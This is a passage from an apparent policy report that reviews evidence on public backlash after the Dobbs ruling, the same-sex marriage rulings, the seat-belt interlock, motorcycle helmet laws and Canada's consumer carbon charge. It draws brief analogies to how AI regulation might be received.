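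The loss of trust in the Court was larger than any change in views on abortion, and it lasted for at least six months. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, compared five national surveys that each included the same three questions about support for the Court as an institution. The share of people who gave no supportive answers was 31.5% in July 2020, 25.5% in March 2021, 45% in July 2022 (just after *Dobbs*), and 40.7% in February 2023. The drop from 45% to 40.7% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

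Gibson interviewed different people each time, so the surveys can't show which individuals lost faith in the Court. The effect may have been fading, though. In 2022 people's opinion of *Dobbs* was closely connected to their support for the Court, especially among those who had heard a lot about the ruling. By 2023 that connection was much weaker, and belief in the rule of law was the best predictor of support.

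### The slower shift since 2022

Over a longer period, support for abortion itself appears to have grown. In *Assessing the Impact of Dobbs on Abortion Perceptions and Attitudes* (2025), Cartwright, Hussain and colleagues at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, compared surveys of women from 2019 to 2023 in Arizona and Wisconsin, which had stricter abortion policies, with surveys in New Jersey. Women in the two stricter states noticed that abortion had become harder to get, but attitudes became more supportive in all three states. News of the ruling could have caused this shift everywhere, but so could an unrelated trend.

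Laurel Elder and Steven Greene, political scientists who co-wrote the book *Not Going Back*, see a larger change. In a 2026 interview with Reid for *The American Prospect*, Elder said that many Democrats, women and young people who used to accept some restrictions now support abortion for any reason. She regards this as a reaction to state bans. The shift resembles a thermostatic response but goes further, because people have changed their view of what the law should allow rather than merely asking for more than they now have.

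Part of the shift would probably have happened without *Dobbs*. Clark and colleagues report that support for legal abortion had already risen by about six points in the decade before the ruling, so the rise of another few points since 2022 might only continue that trend. This makes it hard to say whether the public's reaction to *Dobbs* was large enough to count as a mass opinion backlash against the new restrictions, though opinion did move in the direction a backlash would produce, and the change has lasted for some years.

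Elder also reports that for decades, opponents of abortion were more likely than supporters to treat it as a priority, but that since *Dobbs*, supporters have been much more likely to call it a top issue that motivates them to vote.

### Bans and ballot measures

After the ruling, some of the strictest bans took effect in Texas and 12 other states, mostly in the South. Opponents of the bans turned to ballot measures. The first vote came in Kansas, six weeks after *Dobbs*. The table shows nine of the main results.

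| Year | State | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kansas | Declare that the state constitution contains no right to abortion | Rejected, 59% against |
| 2022 | Kentucky | Declare the same | Rejected, 52% against |
| 2023 | Ohio | Add a right to abortion | Passed, 57% in favour |
| 2024 | Missouri | Add a right to abortion | Passed, 52% in favour |
| 2024 | Nevada | Add a right to abortion (first vote) | Passed, 64% in favour |
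| 2026 | Nevada | Add a right to abortion (second vote) | Passed, 63% in favour |
| 2026 | Missouri | Ban most abortions again | Rejected, 55% against |
| 2026 | Virginia | Add a right to reproductive freedom | Passed |
| 2026 | Idaho | Restore abortion rights | Rejected, about 56% against |

Voters in more than ten states have passed abortion-rights measures since *Dobbs*, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026), and several of those states usually vote Republican. But in 2024 South Dakota's voters rejected an abortion-rights amendment, and one in Florida failed with 57% of the vote because it needed 60%.

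Most of these votes can't show whether opinion changed, because the wording and the electorate differed from state to state. Nevada offers the closest thing to a repeated measurement, because its constitution requires voters to approve such an amendment twice. Support hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, although about a quarter fewer people voted on the question the second time. Nationally, the share of voters who called abortion "very important" fell from 56% before the 2022 midterm elections to 46% before those of 2026, according to Pew Research Center polls. Opinion can apparently hold steady when people pay less attention to an issue, but a campaign that depends on turnout or donations may not survive the loss of attention.

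Missouri shows how elected officials can keep a conflict going after voters have decided. Two years after the state voted to legalise abortion, its legislature put a new ban on the ballot. *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that the same measure would have banned transgender treatment for minors, and that opponents called the combination misleading. Voters rejected the measure. The legislature had countermobilised without any obvious change in public opinion.

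In Idaho, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gave $1 million to the campaign against restoring abortion rights. Such a large single gift fits the pattern of donations that Bishin and colleagues associate with elite-led mobilisation. The gift doesn't show that the church decided the result, because Idaho is one of the most conservative states in the country.

The bans have also done less than their supporters hoped. Women in states with bans can travel elsewhere or order pills by post, and the number of abortions nationwide has risen slightly since 2022. Elder says this has left the anti-abortion movement dissatisfied and looking for further restrictions, which keep the issue in the news.

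### How a popular right came to an end

Roe was overturned despite majority support. For most of the 49 years it stood, its opponents cared more about the issue than its supporters did, and they had one of the two main parties on their side. In its 1980 platform, the Republican Party promised judges who would respect "the sanctity of innocent human life". Changing the Court's membership took decades, but it did not require persuading the public. Many supporters of abortion rights began to treat the issue as a priority only after Roe was overturned.

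An AI rule with 70% support in the polls could be undone in a similar way if its opponents were organised and its supporters paid little attention. *Dobbs* also shows that taking something away can provoke as strong a reaction as granting a new right, which matters for laws that would ban AI products people already use. How strong the reaction to such a ban would be is much less certain. Over half of Americans have had an abortion or know someone close to them who has, and many had settled moral views on it long before 2022. Few AI products are likely to matter that much to the people who would lose them.

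## Did court rulings for same-sex marriage turn the public against it?

Researchers have found no large, lasting turn against same-sex marriage that they can trace to a court ruling. Polls show a dip in support around the first major rulings in 2003, followed by a long rise. Organised opponents still achieved far more than that dip would suggest. Unlike opponents of *Roe v. Wade*, who lost in court and needed 49 years to win, they won early, putting bans into most state constitutions when only two or three states had married same-sex couples. They lost public support within a few years, but the bans are still in 27 state constitutions.

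### The bans came first

The Hawaii Supreme Court started the modern dispute in 1993. In *Baehr v. Lewin*, it held that refusing to let a woman marry another woman was sex discrimination, and sent the case back to a lower court, where the state tried and failed to justify the refusal. But no couple married as a result, because voters amended the state constitution before the Supreme Court could confirm the outcome (Eskridge, 2021, *Marriage Equality's Lessons for Social Movements and Constitutional Change*).

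Opponents elsewhere sought bans before any American state had married a same-sex couple. In January 1996, conservative organisations set up the National Campaign to Protect Marriage to write and promote state bans, and Bishin and colleagues report that 41 states had considered one by the end of the year. Congress also passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages and let each state ignore those from other states. By the end of 2002, still before the first such marriage, three states had written bans into their constitutions. Exclusion bills would similarly deny AI systems a legal personhood that no court has yet granted.

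Massachusetts became the first state to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples on 17 May 2004, after its highest court ruled in their favour in *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* in November 2003. No other state issued any until June 2008, yet between 2004 and 2009 most states voted for constitutional bans, some of which also covered civil unions. Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, count 30 states that adopted constitutional bans between 1992 and early 2014, and 37 that passed ordinary laws to the same effect.

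Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in *Varnum v. Brien* in April 2009. Eskridge counts 35 states that allowed it by January 2015. State courts had legalised it in five, legislatures or voters in 11, and federal courts in 19. The US Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country on 26 June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

### A dip in 2003 and a long rise

The best evidence of a backlash in public opinion comes from 2003. After the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex that June in *Lawrence v. Texas*, support for legal gay sex fell by about ten points in Gallup's polls. Bishin and colleagues acknowledge several studies that found that opinion moved against gay rights after *Lawrence* and again after *Goodridge*.

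The poll results that Gallup (2026) has published on same-sex marriage make it possible to compare the main rulings.

| Ruling | Support before | Support soon after | Support later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goodridge*, November 2003 | 35% (October 2003) | 31% (December 2003) | 28% (March 2005), 39% (about six weeks later) |
| *Varnum*, April 2009 | 40% (May 2008) | 40% (May 2009) | 44% (May 2010) |
| Two Supreme Court rulings, June 2013 | 53% (May 2013) | 54% (July 2013) | 55% (May 2014) |
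| *Obergefell*, June 2015 | 60% (May 2015) | 58% (July 2015) | 61% (May 2016) |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Gallup sometimes asked about marriage right after other questions on gay rights, which seems to have raised support. Support was 33% in March 2004, when Gallup didn't ask those questions first, and 42% two months later, when it did. The *Goodridge* row uses polls without those questions.

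Support had been 39% in a poll that began the day after *Lawrence*, so half of the fall to 31% happened before *Goodridge*. The four points lost after *Goodridge* are within sampling error. The 39% may have been unusually high, since Gallup had found 34% in January 2000. Support then stayed near a third for most of 2004, and the jump from 28% to 39% in the spring of 2005 was too quick to reflect only real changes in opinion. The figures best fit a modest dip in support that lasted less than two years.

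Moral views moved even less. The share of Americans who called gay relations morally acceptable was 44% in May 2003, just before *Lawrence*, 42% in 2004 and 45% in 2005. Some people who told Gallup in the summer of 2003 that gay sex should be illegal may have been objecting to the Court, or to the prospect of same-sex marriage, without changing their moral views.

The dip in support for same-sex marriage was short but badly timed, because it overlapped with the 2004 elections, for which opponents had planned ballot measures in 13 states. But in the polling averages that Eskridge cites, support rose steadily by about two points a year from 2004, even while most states were voting for bans, and overtook opposition in 2011.

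Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, and had fallen to 65% by May 2026. The fall barely exceeds sampling error, but each annual poll since 2023 has been lower than the one before. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report a continuing decline among Republicans, of whom 37% now support it, compared with 87% of Democrats. *Obergefell* probably did not cause the decline, because support kept growing for years after the ruling. Americans have also become less accepting of people who change their gender, so the decline may be part of a wider conservative shift on sex and gender.

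### Experiments and repeated interviews

National averages can hide a reaction within one part of the population. Bishin and colleagues looked for such a reaction in a June 2013 experiment with 2,402 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of four news stories, chosen at random. In one, an Oregon court legalised same-sex marriage, and in another the state legislature did. The other two described a gay pride parade and, as a control, gun policy. Participants then said whether they supported same-sex marriage, how important the issue was to them, and how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians.

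Which story they read made no meaningful difference. The researchers also found no backlash among the people they thought most likely to react, including evangelical Christians, people who worry more about threats, and people who believe strongly in social hierarchy.

Later that month, the Supreme Court struck down most of the Defense of Marriage Act and, in a separate case, cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. Within days, the team gave the gun-policy story to a new sample and found the same attitudes as before the rulings. They concluded in Good Authority that opinion backlash "is not a valid reason to go slow".

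The experiments can't fully support that conclusion. A few days is too short to detect anger that builds during a campaign, and by 2013 more than half of Americans supported same-sex marriage, so these rulings were not ahead of majority opinion. The team did check older survey data and found no sign of a backlash earlier in the dispute that had since died out.

Iowa provides a better test, because only about one in four Iowans supported same-sex marriage when *Varnum* legalised it. In *The legalization of same-sex marriage in a state is a signal*, Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert (2014) describe interviews with the same Iowans just days before and after the ruling. Support rose from 26.8% to 28.7% overall and, other things being equal, by 6.5 points among people with gay friends or relatives and 3.4 points among non-evangelicals. By November 2013 nearly half of Iowans were in favour.

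In *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay also used repeated interviews from around the time of the 2013 Supreme Court rulings. They found no large or lasting negative reaction, according to the Williams Institute's summary, *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016). The few people who changed their minds were mostly opponents who became more accepting.

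People's perception of public support for same-sex marriage changed more than their own views. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck had more than 1,600 people read an article before *Obergefell* that described a ruling for same-sex marriage as either likely or unlikely. Those who read that it was likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves. The researchers also surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. After the actual ruling, these people thought that public support had grown, but their own attitudes stayed the same.

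The experiment may have changed attitudes because participants read a single article and heard nothing from the other side, whereas the public had been arguing about same-sex marriage for over a decade by 2015. A change in the perceived norm alone can still matter politically, because opponents who think they are outnumbered may be less willing to speak up or give money.

### Where marriage arrived from outside

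The strongest sign of a negative reaction to *Obergefell* comes from the states that had not yet legalised same-sex marriage. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues tracked anti-gay bias in each state using about a million responses collected over 12 years (described in McGill University, 2019). They measured both explicit bias, which people report themselves, and implicit bias, which psychologists infer from how quickly people associate words and images. Bias was already falling and fell faster after a state legalised same-sex marriage. But in the 15 states where it became legal only through *Obergefell*, bias rose after the ruling.

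This is doubtful evidence that people resent having same-sex marriage imposed on them, because much of the comparison group may not have chosen it either. That group, where bias fell faster, consists of the 35 states that had legalised same-sex marriage before *Obergefell*. Eskridge also counts 35 such states, and federal courts had imposed it on 19 of them. If the two lists match, that is more than half the group. The other 15 states may have reacted differently because they were already more conservative. Eric Hehman, a co-author of the research, suggests that support there had not yet reached a tipping point, and told Inverse that the rise in bias had probably levelled off since.

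*Backlash or a Positive Response?* reports that support for same-sex marriage in Nebraska, one of the holdout states, was significantly higher in surveys taken after *Obergefell* than in those taken before. This does not refute Ofosu's result, which concerned bias against gay people rather than opposition to their marriages, but it makes a general backlash in these states less likely.

Some evidence from abroad suggests a backlash. In *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) used a survey that was under way in Israel when the American ruling made the news, and found that attitudes to homosexuality became more negative. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this "anticipatory backlash", a reaction to a change that people fear may reach their own country.

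Barclay and Flores combined national polls with census data to estimate support in every state in each year from 1992 to 2015. In the year when a state's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage or civil unions, support was 1.89 points lower than otherwise expected, a drop that barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Each year of legal same-sex marriage then added 1.18 points, enough to cancel even a permanent drop of that size in about 1.6 years (1.89 ÷ 1.18).

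The drop was larger, at 3.41 points, in years when a state adopted a constitutional ban. Campaigns for bans may therefore have turned more people against same-sex marriage than the courts did, although campaigners may also have acted when opinion was already moving their way. Likewise, legislation may not have caused all of the 5.10-point rise in years when a legislature acted, since legislators probably tended to wait for a favourable trend.

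### How three Iowa judges lost their seats

The most famous case of supposed backlash is from Iowa, where in November 2010 voters removed three of the justices who had decided *Varnum*. Iowa's judges face retention elections, in which voters decide only whether to keep them. Marsha Ternus, Michael Streit and David Baker each received about 45% of the vote, and they were the first Iowa justices to lose a retention election in the 48 years since the state introduced these elections. The political scientists Clopton and Peters (2013) and Harris (2019) attribute the result to voters' reaction to the ruling, and much of the press called it a backlash.

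Bishin and colleagues chose Iowa as a hard test of their rival theory of elite-led mobilisation. They argue that, besides changes in the law, leaders who oppose gay rights need money, publicity and access to politicians, and that a ruling gives them an occasion to ask for all three.

The national campaign for bans fits this description. In June 2003, five months before *Goodridge*, leaders of the Christian right formed the Arlington Group to refocus their movement on marriage. It grew to include some 70 organisations and worked closely with President Bush's re-election campaign. *Goodridge* probably helped the group win votes, but cannot have been the reason for founding it.

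In Iowa, Bob Vander Plaats launched the campaign against the judges in August 2010, 16 months after the ruling and after he had lost the Republican primary for governor. Opponents ran hundreds of television advertisements and collected signatures from 834 pastors. The judges refused to campaign, and an outside group began advertising on their behalf less than three weeks before the vote.

If the public had been angry, the campaign against the judges should have drawn many small donations from inside Iowa. Bishin and colleagues compared donations to that campaign with donations to candidates in two other statewide races that year.

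| Iowa campaign, 2010 | Donors | Average donation | Share of money from Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the three judges | 6 | About $165,000 | 1% |
| Roxanne Conlin, Democrat, for the US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | About 60% |
| Terry Branstad, Republican, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | About 76% |

Iowans were willing to donate to political campaigns, even Conlin's, which lost by nearly 31 points, but almost none of them donated to the effort to remove the judges.

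The donations show who paid for the campaign, but not why more than half of voters followed it. In Alaska that year, Justice Dana Fabe kept her seat even though her opponents raised 96% of their money outside the state. Two years later, David Wiggins, a fourth Iowa justice from the *Varnum* case, also kept his seat, although his opponents spent more against him than against any of the first three and raised most of the money inside Iowa.

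To study voters, Bishin and colleagues looked at roll-off, the share of people who vote in the main race but skip a lesser one. The retention vote was on the back of the ballot, and the campaign told religious conservatives to turn it over. In 2002, when Streit had last faced the voters, 39% of the people who voted for governor skipped his race (405,160 of 1,025,802). In 2010, about 13% did.

Roll-off fell most in counties with many evangelicals, by about 6 points more for each additional 10 percentage points of evangelicals in the county. These counties also turned against the judges more sharply than others did, even after accounting for their support for Barack Obama in 2008. Bishin and colleagues take this as evidence that the campaign mobilised the people it targeted.

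They also write that roll-off fell only in evangelical counties, but their own equation gives a fall of about 18 points even for a county with no evangelicals and no change in turnout. Most of the statewide fall of 26 points therefore seems to have been common to all kinds of counties. Either the campaign reached far beyond churchgoers, or many Iowans cared about the race without it. County figures also cannot distinguish evangelicals whom pastors stirred up from those who were already angry. In the interviews after *Varnum*, 55% of evangelicals called same-sex marriage a very important issue or the most important one, compared with 25% of everyone else.

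The two explanations can be reconciled. The judges very likely lost because of *Varnum*, as Clopton, Peters and Harris hold. But about three-quarters of Iowans did not support same-sex marriage before the ruling, so there were more than enough opponents to remove the judges without anyone changing sides. The campaign made the issue salient and gave opponents an easy way to act on an opinion they already held. Support for same-sex marriage in Iowa had risen to about 36% by March 2011, so Iowa was not a case of mass opinion backlash, even if many voters were furious.

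The ruling also survived. Opponents had demanded a constitutional amendment as soon as the court announced its decision, but Iowa never adopted one.

### What the bans cost

Rosenberg was wrong in 2009 that lawsuits had set marriage equality back by a generation, since *Obergefell* came six years later. The claim that court rulings provoked the bans is much better supported. Few states had an explicit ban before *Baehr*, and dozens considered one within three years. The same rulings also made the first marriages possible, and Eskridge argues that Massachusetts set off the rise in support by showing the rest of the country what same-sex marriage looked like. Nobody knows how quickly opinion would have changed if no court had acted, so the net effect of going to court remains uncertain, but it seems unlikely to have been negative over the whole period.

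At first, most of the bans took little away from couples. In Virginia, for example, same-sex couples already could not marry when voters approved a constitutional ban in 2006. The ban mattered because it stopped the legislature and state courts from allowing same-sex marriage later, when opinion had changed. A federal judge struck it down in 2014, but the wording stayed in the constitution until voters chose to remove it in November 2026, effective January 2027.

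Virginia is only the fifth state to repeal a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, after Nevada in 2020 and California, Colorado and Hawaii in 2024. *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote* (McFall, 2026) lists 26 others that still have one. These bans have no force while *Obergefell* stands. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2025, when it declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. But *The Kids Really Are All Right* (Ms. Magazine, 2026) reports that activists have stepped up their campaign to overturn it. If they succeeded, many of the old bans could take effect again. A 2022 federal law would still require those states to recognise marriages from elsewhere, but not to issue licences. Supporters of same-sex marriage first outnumbered opponents fifteen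 years ago, but couples in much of the country still depend on a court ruling for the right to marry in their own state.

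## Why were some safety rules repealed after public anger while others lasted?

Rights rulings are an imperfect guide to how the public will react to safety regulation. Court rulings for same-sex marriage did not require most people to change anything in their own lives, whereas safety rules take a little time, comfort or money from millions of people, including many who have no moral view on the subject. In the 1970s American drivers got a rule requiring a seat-belt device repealed within 15 months, but they later accepted fines for not wearing a belt. Most American states dropped or cut back their motorcycle helmet laws, and Canada ended a carbon charge on consumers while keeping one on industry.

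### How a law gains defenders

Discussing the book *Reforms at Risk* on a Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted", because governments can still repeal or erode them. Policy feedback largely determines whether they do.

Feedback protects a law when people have invested in it. A firm buys equipment or redesigns a product to suit a new rule, or a family plans its retirement around a new benefit. Repeal would hurt them, so they have a reason to oppose it, and that reason grows stronger as they invest more. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, carriers rebuilt their route networks, and the old system soon no longer existed.

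A reform is also more likely to last if people can see what they gain from it. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, a tremendous political success, and its members know what they would lose without it. But their paper *The Struggle to Remake Politics* also warns that a reform's power to create its own support is "contingent, conditional, and contested".

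Safety rules are at a disadvantage because their burdens are easier to notice than their benefits. Drivers feel a seat belt on every trip, but nobody can name the people who would have died without one. Rules to prevent AI accidents would have the same disadvantage.

### The car that would not start

Only 12 to 15% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, although a federal standard required manufacturers to fit them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted automatic protection, mainly air bags, that would work without the driver's help, but air bags were not ready. As a stopgap, from 15 August 1973 it required an ignition interlock in new cars that lacked automatic protection. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. Drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying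 a knot in it, and the interlock defeated both tricks.

The interlock increased seat belt use at first. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review of such devices, describes a study at 138 sites in which 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But many owners learned to disconnect the interlock, and belt use fell again.

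NHTSA had done little to find out how people would react to the interlock. The Transportation Research Board could find only one earlier study that the agency had funded. It used rental cars, which few people tamper with, so it was a poor guide to behaviour in private cars. However, a third of the drivers in the study said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. The interlock also had unreliable sensors, and drivers could not let the engine idle without wearing a belt.

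After motorists complained to their representatives, the U.S. Congress passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* in October of that year, barring NHTSA from requiring a seat-belt interlock or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The eight-second warning had little effect in a later test on rental cars in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts with it and 12.8% without it.

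The same section of the law also restricted rules on air bags, although few drivers had ever owned a car with one. NHTSA now generally had to send any standard requiring protection other than belts to Congress, where the two houses had 60 days to block it. As in the hypothetical case of AI property rights, anger at one measure spread to another, though Congress only made air-bag rules harder to pass.

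The interlock ban has lasted longer than the technology's early faults. It was still in the U.S. Code (*49 U.S.C. § 30124*) in November 2024, although the section no longer limits buzzers.

The evidence points to real public anger rather than an industry campaign. Drivers disabled the interlock in their own cars, and the Transportation Research Board's account describes complaints from motorists but no organised effort by manufacturers. Public anger is a weaker explanation for the air-bag clause, because manufacturers had more to gain from it than drivers did and may have benefited from anger about something else. There are no repeated polls from the period, so we cannot tell whether the interlock changed people's minds about car safety or only annoyed them.

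### Why belt laws lasted

Laws that fined people for not wearing a seat belt looked no more promising. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up, whether through a device like the interlock or fines.

The car industry helped to change the politics. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, starting with 1987 models. She offered to consider dropping the requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed suitable belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers therefore set up an organisation called Traffic Safety Now to lobby for such laws. By the time the group closed in 1992, 93% of Americans lived in states with a belt law. But the states had missed Dole's target, so manufacturers still had to fit air bags or automatic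 belts.

In 1986 voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their seat belt laws, though both states later passed new ones. By the early 2000s, every state except New Hampshire required adults to wear seat belts, and the share who did so had risen from about 14% in 1984 to about 75%.

Belt use was no higher in 1984 than in the early 1970s, so an existing habit does not explain why the belt laws lasted. One difference is that the laws imposed much less on drivers. A driver without a belt could still start the car, and in most states police could fine drivers only after stopping them for something else. Lenient enforcement probably reduced the laws' effect. In 2002, belt use was 80% where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt, and 69% elsewhere. But a weak law that survives can be strengthened later, and several states strengthened theirs in the 1990s.

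Opposition to the seat belt laws also shrank as more people got into the habit of wearing a belt. The Transportation Research Board points out that people who always wear one would rarely notice even an intrusive reminder. A fine would rarely affect them either, so they had little to gain from repeal, and the laws could survive without the industry's money. The interlock might have had the same effect if it had lasted, but drivers who disconnected it never formed the habit.

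### Helmet laws without the federal penalty

Motorcycle helmet laws were as strict as seat belt laws and at least as effective, but many states repealed them. The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government withhold all highway safety grants and 10% of highway construction money from states that did not meet federal standards. A 1967 standard required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, and by 1975, 47 states had complied.

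That year the Secretary of Transportation moved to penalise the other three states, California, Illinois and Utah. Riders wrote to Congress in protest, and both houses voted to remove the penalty. *Up Front*, a column in the motorcycling magazine Cycle World, credited the riders' letters for the vote. The change became law in May 1976. Livingston, in *A Case for Helmet Use*, reports that by 1979, 27 states had repealed their laws or limited them to riders under 18.

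Most people do not seem to have wanted motorcycle helmet laws repealed. Lynn (1978) collected polls from several states in *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation*. In Virginia, 92% of non-motorcyclists and 81% of motorcyclists supported the state's helmet law. In Wisconsin, nearly all car drivers and 62% of motorcyclists favoured one. But Wisconsin limited its law to young riders while Virginia kept its own, so public support is a poor explanation for which laws survived. Riders' support also depended on how strict the law was. In Utah, 75% of motorcyclists favoured the state's law, which applied only above 35 miles an hour, but 29% wanted one that applied at all speeds.

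When Lynn asked highway safety officials in the states that had repealed their laws what had happened, all of them mentioned pressure from organised riders, most often from a group called ABATE. Its members packed committee hearings, wrote letters and held large demonstrations. Some officials thought legislators had mistaken the demonstrations for the views of their constituents. Opponents also circulated amateur research, including a claim that helmets caused calluses on the ears that could lead to cancer. The officials supported the laws and so had reason to blame a lobby for their repeal, but the riders give much the same account. ABATE of Wisconsin's *Groups Coming Together* celebrates winning repeal in four years and gathering the two-thirds majorities needed to override the governor's veto.

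The riders' campaign was countermobilisation without an obvious change in public opinion. Bishin and colleagues also found this in Iowa, but six donors paid for the campaign against the judges there, whereas the riders were ordinary people who had to follow the rule themselves and already belonged to clubs. There is also little sign that an industry backed the riders. Livingston, a NHTSA official, notes that the major manufacturers all endorsed helmet use, though this does not mean they supported laws requiring it.

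### Why the deaths did not bring the laws back

Motorcycle deaths rose 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. Part of the rise came from growth in motorcycling, so comparisons within states show the effect of repeal better. The General Accounting Office, which investigated federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 46 studies of helmets and helmet laws. Its report, *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives and Reduce Costs to Society* (1991), found that death rates were generally 20 to 40% lower while a law covered all riders than before it passed or after its repeal. In states that researchers followed through both changes, death rates rose after repeal by about as much as they had fallen after the law passed.

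The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2025) has collected results from later changes.

| State | Change to the law covering all riders | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Enacted, 1989 | −12% |
| California | Enacted, 1992 | −38% |
| Arkansas | Repealed, 1997 | +21% |
| Texas | Repealed, 1997 | +31% |
| Kentucky | Repealed, 1998 | +50% |
| Louisiana | Repealed, 1999 | +100% |
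| Florida | Repealed, 2000 | +25% per registered motorcycle |
| Michigan | Repealed, 2012 | No change |

The overall direction of these figures is clear, but the differences between states mean little because the figures come from different studies and the number of riders may also have changed.

Legislators had evidence about the effects of repealing helmet laws. A study ordered by Congress in 1978 found that helmet use in Colorado had fallen from 99.7% of riders to about 60%. Yet only six states passed helmet laws covering all riders between 1982 and 1991.

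One reason some safety rules were repealed is that nobody could see the lives they would save. In 1990, 3,238 riders died, or roughly 7 for every 10,000 of the country's approximately 4.4 million registered motorcycles. If a helmet law cut that rate by 20 to 40%, it would save 1.5 to 3 lives a year per 10,000 motorcycles. At that rate, a club of 100 riders would have to wear helmets for roughly 35 to 70 years to save one member. They would never know which member it was, but they would all notice the discomfort on the first hot day.

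The deaths after repeal were also easy to blame on something else, because they happened one at a time and many had other causes. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* notes that 27% of motorcyclists killed in 2005 were legally drunk.

Some organisations had a financial interest in keeping helmet laws, because injured riders cost more to treat if they weren't wearing helmets. An insurers' association and a hospital council opposed repeal in Pennsylvania, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, but the state repealed its law anyway. Motorcycle injuries are only one of an insurer's many costs, while members of ABATE had joined partly because of the helmet law.

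The fall in helmet use also shows that the laws had not created much of a habit. About four in ten Colorado riders stopped wearing helmets once they had the choice, so the law had not weakened opposition the way belt laws did.

Congress later offered incentives for helmet laws but repealed them in 1995. States again dropped their laws, including Texas and Louisiana, which had reinstated theirs only in the 1980s. Twice, states had passed laws because of federal money, and many would not keep them without it. But some laws did not depend on the federal penalty alone, since 19 states still required all riders to wear helmets after the first wave of repeals.

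### A carbon charge with a rebate

Canada's consumer carbon price had an advantage over helmet laws because the government returned most of the revenue to households. From 2019, the federal government charged for the carbon in fuels such as petrol and natural gas in provinces without a suitable system of their own. The same legislation set up a separate price for large industrial emitters.

In March 2025 Canada's federal government cut the fuel charge to zero from 1 April and ended the rebate, but kept the industrial price, as EY's *Canada is eliminating consumer carbon tax* (2025) explains. The government acted by regulation, without waiting for Parliament to repeal the law. British Columbia also ended its own consumer carbon tax and kept its focus on large emitters, according to EnergyRates.ca. Restoring the federal charge would take more than raising the rate again, because the government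 announced in *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) that it would cancel the registrations of the businesses that collected the charge.

The charge had become less popular even though many households gained from it. Heatmap, a climate news site, reports that support fell from 56% in 2021 to 45%, and from 83% to 70% among supporters of the governing Liberal Party. Parliament's budget office calculated that middle-income households in Ontario received an average of $117 a year more in rebates than they paid. That figure left out the charge's small harm to the economy, so some people who felt worse off were right.

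Most people probably weren't making that calculation. They saw fuel prices every time they filled the tank, but until 2021 the rebate was part of their annual tax return. Even after the government began paying it every three months, the payments were poorly labelled, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*. The group campaigned for the rebate, so it has reason to blame the policy's presentation rather than the policy itself. Better publicity might not have been enough. The Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?*, a report on a national poll, found that more Canadians had become aware of the rebate, but the largest group still believed they paid more than they got back.

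The 11-point fall in support comes closer to a mass opinion backlash than anything that followed the marriage rulings. Some of it may have been a thermostatic response, since the charge normally rose each April and people who accepted the original rate might have opposed a higher one. The opposition Conservatives also campaigned hard against the charge while other living costs were rising. National polls cannot separate these causes or show whether the people who paid the most were the ones who turned against the charge.

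*The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone et al., 2024) surveyed car owners in Milan after the city banned many older, polluting cars from most of its streets. Owners of banned cars were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the Lega, a right-wing populist party, than owners of similar cars that were still allowed. They had not turned against environmental protection in general, and those the city compensated were no more likely than others to switch to the Lega.

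In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2016) found a similarly local reaction to wind power in Ontario. The governing party lost between 4 and 10% of the vote in areas within about three kilometres of wind turbines. In both places, the voters who reacted were those who bore the burden. A charge on fuel affects almost every household, so many more people have a reason to react. Milan's experience suggests that compensation can prevent this reaction, but Canada's suggests that people must also connect the payment with the cost.

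Many households lost money when the rebate ended, which should have given it defenders. Shiell and Dahir (2025), in *From Rebate to Rate Cut*, argue that poorer households lost out even after the government cut income tax that July. But people who did not know they were gaining had little reason to fight for the policy. Most of them also had not made investments that depended on it, though someone who had bought an electric car would have saved less once petrol became cheaper.

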